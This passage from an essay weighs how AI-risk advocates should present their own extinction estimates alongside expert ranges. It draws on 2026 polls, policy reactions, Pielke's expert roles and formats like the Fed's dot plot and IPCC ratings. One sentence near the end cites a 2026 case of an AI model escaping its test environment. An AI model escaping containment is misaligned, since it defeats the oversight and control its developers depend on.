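A few days after the warnings, on 13–15 September, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for *Politico* about AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, or 63% in all. People often choose poll answers without much thought, but it is striking that about one in six respondents picked an answer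 close to MIRI's view, since Herd had warned that near-certainty "sounds crazy".

The poll also asked whether AI leaders who warn of extinction really believe it. About half of respondents thought they do, and 26% thought they say it as marketing. The question was about company leaders, who have the clearest motive to exaggerate, not researchers or campaigners.

Later that month, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

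These results are hard to compare with earlier polls because the questions were different. In the 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares used for comparison, 70% of US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with it in its survey. Since two polls about the same statement can differ by 11 points, a modest change between polls with different questions is weak evidence that opinion changed. Trippenbach and colleagues had also found that, in various polls up to 2025, consistently about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

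Concern was therefore widespread before Coxon resigned, and the September polls can't show that he or Hubinger increased it. They also don't show that either man lost the public's trust, because nobody had asked about that beforehand. But if warnings of extinction made the whole subject look ridiculous, fewer people polled within a week of the most widely read warning yet would probably have said the risk was at least moderate.

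People may have started to think about AI doom more. Trippenbach and colleagues note that in a June 2025 survey of five countries, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. In September 2026, Axios described the question of doom as suddenly real for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people.

Even this had several causes. The Hugging Face incident had come to light in August, and Americans were already unhappy with AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for slower development. Safety groups had also begun paying for videos for a mass audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that one group, ControlAI, had sponsored an episode of the science programme SciShow that got 1.8 million views. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wanted to close a "massive awareness gap" between the campaigners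 and the public.

A pause in AI development was popular too. In the Public First poll, 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue. Kotcher's fictional climate scientist lost credibility only when he backed an unpopular policy, so an advocate who asks for a pause probably risks little credibility with the general public. She may risk more with conservatives, because 44% of Donald Trump's voters favoured a pause, compared with 58% of Kamala Harris's, and the company leaders' warnings had failed to move conservatives in the focus groups.

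### Policy work

The third claim is that extreme estimates hinder several kinds of policy work. One worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to their university's summary, people remained aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings.

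The focus groups suggest that people who find the warnings unbelievable may still support regulation. Engagious tested six measures, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. In the first round, participants supported the measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as a general idea but grudgingly accepted the specific proposals.

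Advocates of such measures may therefore not need the public to believe anyone's P(doom), but advocates of a worldwide halt probably do, because few people would accept such a drastic measure just to prevent incidents or protect jobs. Even so, some of the conservative men were open to part of MIRI's programme. They feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

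Officials may react differently from focus groups. In the days after Hubinger's post, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". But on 14 September, according to the Associated Press, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". He also resisted a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders).

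On 4 October, about four weeks after Coxon resigned, Trump announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. Supporters of blunt warnings could say that the warnings worked, since Trump set up the task force less than three weeks after calling the danger a hoax. People who share Herd's worries could answer that the warnings first provoked him into taking the opposite side, and that a task force falls far short of a law.

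The order of events can't settle this, because Trump had other reasons to act, including midterm elections in November and a poll in which 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. He might have announced the same task force even if Hubinger had never given a number. But the announcement counts against the strongest version of the credibility argument, in which officials stop listening once anyone mentions extinction. It doesn't show whether they would have listened to someone who put the chance at 95%, because the estimate that caused the alarm was a little over 10%.

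## Statements that give both, and a division of roles

An advocate can give her own estimate and the range of expert views in the same statement. She has to say what event, period and condition her estimate covers, whose views make up the range, and why she departs from it. The reason matters as much as the numbers, because without it listeners learn that she disagrees with most of her colleagues but get no help in deciding whom to believe.

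### One estimate for three audiences

Suppose an advocate is 95% sure that everyone will die by 2100 if someone builds superintelligence with present methods by then, and thinks it 60% likely that someone will. Her overall estimate is then 57%, which covers the same event and period as the extinction question in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the median AI expert answered 3%. She should compare the experts' 3% with her 57%, not her 95%, because nobody told the experts to assume that superintelligence gets built.

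A newspaper might give her three sentences:

> I think AI will more likely than not kill everyone by 2100. Most experts disagree. In a 2022 study, half the AI specialists put the chance at 3% or less. Many researchers expect us to learn from smaller accidents first, but I don't think those lessons will carry over to machines smarter than we are.

In testimony to legislators she has more time, and staff will check her figures:

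> If anyone uses present methods to build AI that far exceeds human ability, I think there's a 95% chance that it kills everyone. I think there's a 60% chance that someone will build it that way by 2100, so my overall estimate is 57%. When I allow for how many of my colleagues disagree, it falls to about 28%. These numbers are judgements, not the output of a tested model. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts answered between 0.25% and 12%. My estimate is much higher than theirs mainly because I don't expect what we learn from controlling weaker systems to hold for one that can outwit us. If it does hold, my 95% is much too high.

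To a student she could say:

> Before I tell you what I think, could you write down your own guess? I think AI will probably kill everyone this century. Many people who know at least as much as I do think I'm badly wrong, and some of them would put the chance at one in a hundred or less. We mostly argue about whether fixing the problems in today's AI will teach us how to control something much smarter. After you've read one person on each side, I'd like to hear which step of my argument you'd reject.

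The newspaper version leaves out her condition, so readers can't tell that she would be much less worried if governments stopped anyone building superintelligence. She could restore it by opening with "If anyone builds superintelligence the way companies are trying to now, I expect it to kill everyone". But the experts' 3% in the next sentence would then be an estimate of something different, and she would struggle to fit both her condition and a fair comparison into so little space.

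The witness presents the 95% and the 60% separately, so that a legislator who rejects the 95% can still ask how a law would change the 60%. She also tells the committee which belief her estimate depends on, so its members can ask the next witness about that belief.

The student writes down a guess first so that the advocate's number doesn't shape it. Otherwise this version mostly follows the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide for ordinary conversations. It advises people to avoid jargon, listen, tell the story of how they came to worry, and admit that experts disagree and that nobody in AI safety has all the answers. The guide's sample explanation is weaker than its advice because it describes the chance that people can't control much smarter AI as "a good chance", which one student will take to mean 20% and another 80%.

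An advocate also has a selfish reason to include uncertainty. In a multi-stage experiment with 1,600 people in Britain, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026, *Anchors aweigh?*) showed some participants a central bank's inflation forecast as a single figure and others a fan chart, which surrounds the forecast with bands that widen over time. The single figure anchored expectations slightly better at first. But when inflation missed the forecast, expectations drifted less among people who had seen the fan chart. The researchers compare the chart to an insurance policy for the bank's reputation.

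A fan chart shows how unsure one forecaster is, not how much forecasters disagree, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be scored because nobody would survive to do it. But advocates also forecast when powerful AI will arrive, and those dates can pass without it arriving, as the ones Yudkowsky gave around 2000 did. An advocate who said when giving the date that most experts expected something else has less to explain if the forecast turns out wrong.

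### What the headline keeps

A headline writer can keep an advocate's estimate and cut the rest of her statement. Something similar happened in July 2026 to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by staff of the leading AI companies. ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, opens by saying that the signatories urged the US government to slow AI development. They had actually asked for tools that would make it possible to slow AI later. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, explained that the letter does not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Stan's headline kept this distinction and was no longer than CNN's.

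The letter contains no probability, so leaving out numbers would not have prevented the mistake. Reporting only a survey doesn't prevent such mistakes either, since journalists turned the median answer of AI researchers in 2023 into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. An advocate who gives both her own estimate and the range of expert views will get the same headline as one who gives only her own estimate, but people who read the article will learn more from her statement.

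She can also make the range harder to cut. "I'm far more worried than most experts" is short enough for a headline, and a journalist who quotes it has to quote the disagreement too. "57%" is easier to quote alone, so the newspaper version above describes her estimate in words. An editor may still cut or change her words, but she can publish the full statement where readers can check it.

### Advocates and brokers

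Perhaps no single organisation needs to provide both. Yams thought MIRI was poorly suited to representing scientific consensus, and that this was partly why AI Impacts, which surveys researchers, was a separate project. On this view, MIRI argues its case, AI Impacts reports what researchers think, and the public can consult both.

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke distinguishes four roles for experts. A pure scientist stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the range of policy options, often to one preferred policy, and an honest broker clarifies or widens that range. Pielke compares honest brokers to travel websites, which show people possible destinations without recommending one.

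By these definitions, a survey of P(doom) is an arbiter's work, because it answers a factual question about what AI researchers believe and doesn't tell a government what it could do. Herd asked only for an arbiter's work. An honest broker would set out the options, such as a worldwide halt, compulsory testing, tools for a later slowdown or no new law, and explain what each would achieve if the risk were 1%, 10% or 95%.

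MIRI is an issue advocate, a role Pielke calls fundamental to a healthy democracy. He also thinks brokers are sometimes unnecessary because rival advocates together already cover the available choices. This supports yams's position. But Pielke also thinks that most political issues have plenty of advocates and that arbiters and brokers need deliberate institutional support. In his book, he goes further and warns that issue advocacy threatens to crowd out the other roles.

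Dividing the roles also works only if the public hears from more than one of them. A research group's survey is unlikely to reach nearly as many people as Coxon's resignation post did, and someone who learns about AI risk from an advocate may never hear of AI Impacts. MIRI could easily fix this by naming the surveys and saying that most respondents are less worried than it is. It could do so while remaining an advocate, without running a survey or promising to follow one.

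Pielke adds a fifth role to his scheme, the stealth issue advocate, who presents advocacy as science. He considers this the quickest way to politicise science badly, and he thinks people who call themselves science communicators without considering which role they are playing are likely to become stealth advocates. AI risk involves both high uncertainty and conflicting values. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* summarises Pielke's position that scientists should choose between open advocacy and brokerage under those conditions.

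Herd's proposal could go wrong in this way. He wanted MIRI to report the range partly because he expected it to alarm people more effectively than near-certainty does. MIRI would closely fit Pielke's description if it presented itself as a neutral reporter of expert opinion while choosing the range for its effect, privately being sure of doom, and seeking a halt. It would also break the duty not to mislead people about its own view. MIRI could avoid both problems by saying "We want a halt, and here is what other experts think."

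The broker's role is also hard to fill. *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book in The New Atlantis, describes an honest broker as having no stake or stated interest in the outcome. But everybody has a stake in whether humanity survives, and people who choose to study the question usually have opinions about it. Pielke argues that individuals can rarely act as arbiters or brokers on heated issues, and that committees do it better. A committee with both MIRI researchers and sceptics on it would be easier to trust than a survey team whose members all lean one way, even if the team's methods were sound.

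### Sentences that many people can sign

Advocates can also leave out the estimate and collect signatures, as the Center for AI Safety did for its 2023 sentence on extinction. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice such concerns, and that the statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a fact and knows that the others know it. A researcher who has seen Hinton's name on the list can mention extinction at work with less risk of seeming alone in the concern.

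Fewer people would have signed the statement if it had included a number. Amodei, Hinton, Legg and Mostaque all signed, and their published estimates vary widely, though these are for different outcomes and periods. The organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the names are good evidence of who agreed.

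Signatures are poor evidence of how much each person worries. A 0.5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths, so someone with an estimate that low could sign as sincerely as someone at 99%. A list of signatures also can't show what share of experts agree, because it leaves out the people who read the statement and declined. *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, which announced the statement, mentions that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta. Readers can only guess whether Meta's executives disagreed, had other reasons for not signing or were never asked.

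*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) requires even less agreement about the danger and never mentions extinction. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it, and want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The 1,171 signatories include Amodei, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and, this time, Meta AI. Some of them probably would not have signed a promise to slow down immediately. Because the statement asks only for the ability to slow down, people could sign it whether they wanted to do so soon or hoped it would never be necessary.

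The letter's website includes some of the individual views that the shared text leaves out, in 76 personal comments that do not represent the companies' positions. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and thought people must coordinate to slow it "to survive". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would create common knowledge about the "possible need" for coordination. Laura Weidinger of Google began with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity" and asked for assurances on governance and safety. Readers can see from these comments that the three would be very unlikely to agree on a P(doom).

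Organisers of future statements could add an optional box for each signatory to estimate the probability of the same event over the same period. The answers would still come from a self-selected group, and journalists would quote the highest. But the public would learn that people who sign the same one-sentence statement can have estimates as different as 2% and 80%.

### Dots, ratings and footnotes

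Some institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, have published their members' disagreements for years. Four times a year since 2012, the Fed's policymakers, of whom there are up to 19, have each said where interest rates should be at the end of that year and the next few. A chart shows each answer as an anonymous dot, and a table gives the median, the full range, and a "central tendency" that leaves out the three highest and three lowest answers. According to the July report from the Federal Reserve (2026), each official gives the rate path that he or she considers most likely to achieve good results for jobs and prices, so the dots aren't quite forecasts.

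The June 2026 chart shows why the dots are worth printing. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* that, of the 18 officials who took part, nine thought rates would have to rise that year, eight wanted to hold them and one wanted a cut. With 18 answers, the median is the average of the middle two, so the published 3.8% fell between the officials who wanted to hold and those who wanted a rise. The St Louis Fed's FRED Blog (2025) had already noted that attention to the median hides how widely individual officials differ. A chart of P(doom) estimates would likewise show how widely individual superforecasters differ behind their 0.4%.

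Showing disagreement doesn't necessarily obscure the main message, at least for professionals. *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026), a Chicago Fed study, found that when the median dot is 0.25 percentage points higher than expected, market forecasts of the rate rise by only about 0.05 points that day. Traders seem to treat the dots as uncertain and conditional. How much the officials disagreed made little difference to the reaction. But bond traders have money at stake and read these charts for a living, so the public may respond differently to a chart about extinction.

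The Fed also warns readers not to treat agreement as accuracy, a mistake people could easily make with AI surveys. In June its officials' projections of economic growth in 2028 ranged from 1.8% to 2.6%. Based on forecasters' errors over the past twenty years, there is about a 70% chance that growth will fall between 0% and 4.4%, a range more than five times as wide. Even if every AI expert put the risk at 5%, they could all be badly wrong, and they have no twenty-year record of errors from which to estimate a wider range.

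An AI version should fix some of the original chart's faults. The chart doesn't link an official's dot to that official's forecasts of inflation and unemployment, so readers can't tell whether two officials disagree about the economy or about how to respond to it. An AI chart could link each person's estimate of the chance that someone builds superintelligence to their estimate of the chance of catastrophe if someone does. Readers could then distinguish the two advocates who both reach 57% for opposite reasons.

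The Fed's fixed forecast dates are also a problem. 金融界's *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes a proposal by Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University, that officials always forecast twelve months ahead. He points out that the March and September forecasts cover very different lengths of time because both run to the same year-end. Survey questions about what will happen "by 2030" have the same problem, since they covered about five years when the LEAP panel began and will soon cover three. Surveys could ask about the next ten years each time.

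The surveys would also have to run often. Engstrom (2026) found in *Anchored to the Dot Plot* that the Federal Reserve's dot plot helps private forecasters on average but keeps them anchored to old numbers after new information arrives. That lag builds up within three months. Advocates still quote AI surveys from 2022 and 2023.

AI risk has no agreed list of forecasters like the Fed's 19 policymakers. Because everyone knows who is on the Fed's list, nobody can change the result by inviting different people. A member can still decline to answer. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, withheld his own projections in June and again in September because he has long thought that publishing them ties officials to a path. He also set up a review of the practice, which was still under way at the end of November.

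The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, grades the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. It uses these grades to judge its confidence in the finding on a five-step scale. For findings it is confident in, it can add a likelihood in words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

Separating confidence from probability would be useful in assessing AI risk. An AI panel could have high confidence that a model has escaped its test environment, because that happened in 2026, and low confidence in any estimate of the probability of extinction. Under the IPCC's rules, it would probably not give such an estimate, which would suit Narayanan and Kapoor. The public might take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely", so the panel would have to explain that when evidence is poor, the risk could be high or low.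 Careful ratings also don't guarantee neutrality. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Pielke accuses the IPCC itself of stealth advocacy through assumptions built into its analysis.

The Fed and the IPCC both do little to represent a lone dissenter's view. The Fed official who wanted a cut in June appears only as an unexplained dot, and a dissent on the IPCC may do no more than lower a rating. American intelligence agencies handle dissent better. Their representatives go through the draft of a joint National Intelligence Estimate together, and an agency that still disagrees can record its view and reasons under its own name, in the text or a footnote. *Objectivity*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies, lists general standards for their analysts, who must separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and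 explain any change from earlier judgements.

MIRI would gain most from this format, because a dot or a rating can't convey its argument. A joint report on AI could state what most of its authors believe about a takeover, and MIRI could explain in a named dissent why it expects no survivors. Sceptics could also dissent, explaining why they are less worried than the majority. Readers would see which steps of the argument the authors dispute, and advocates who later changed their estimates would have to say why.

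The version that the public reads has to include the dissent. In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau found no compelling case for this, and it turned out to be right. The classified estimate included the bureau's reasons, but the public version released that month left out its dissent.
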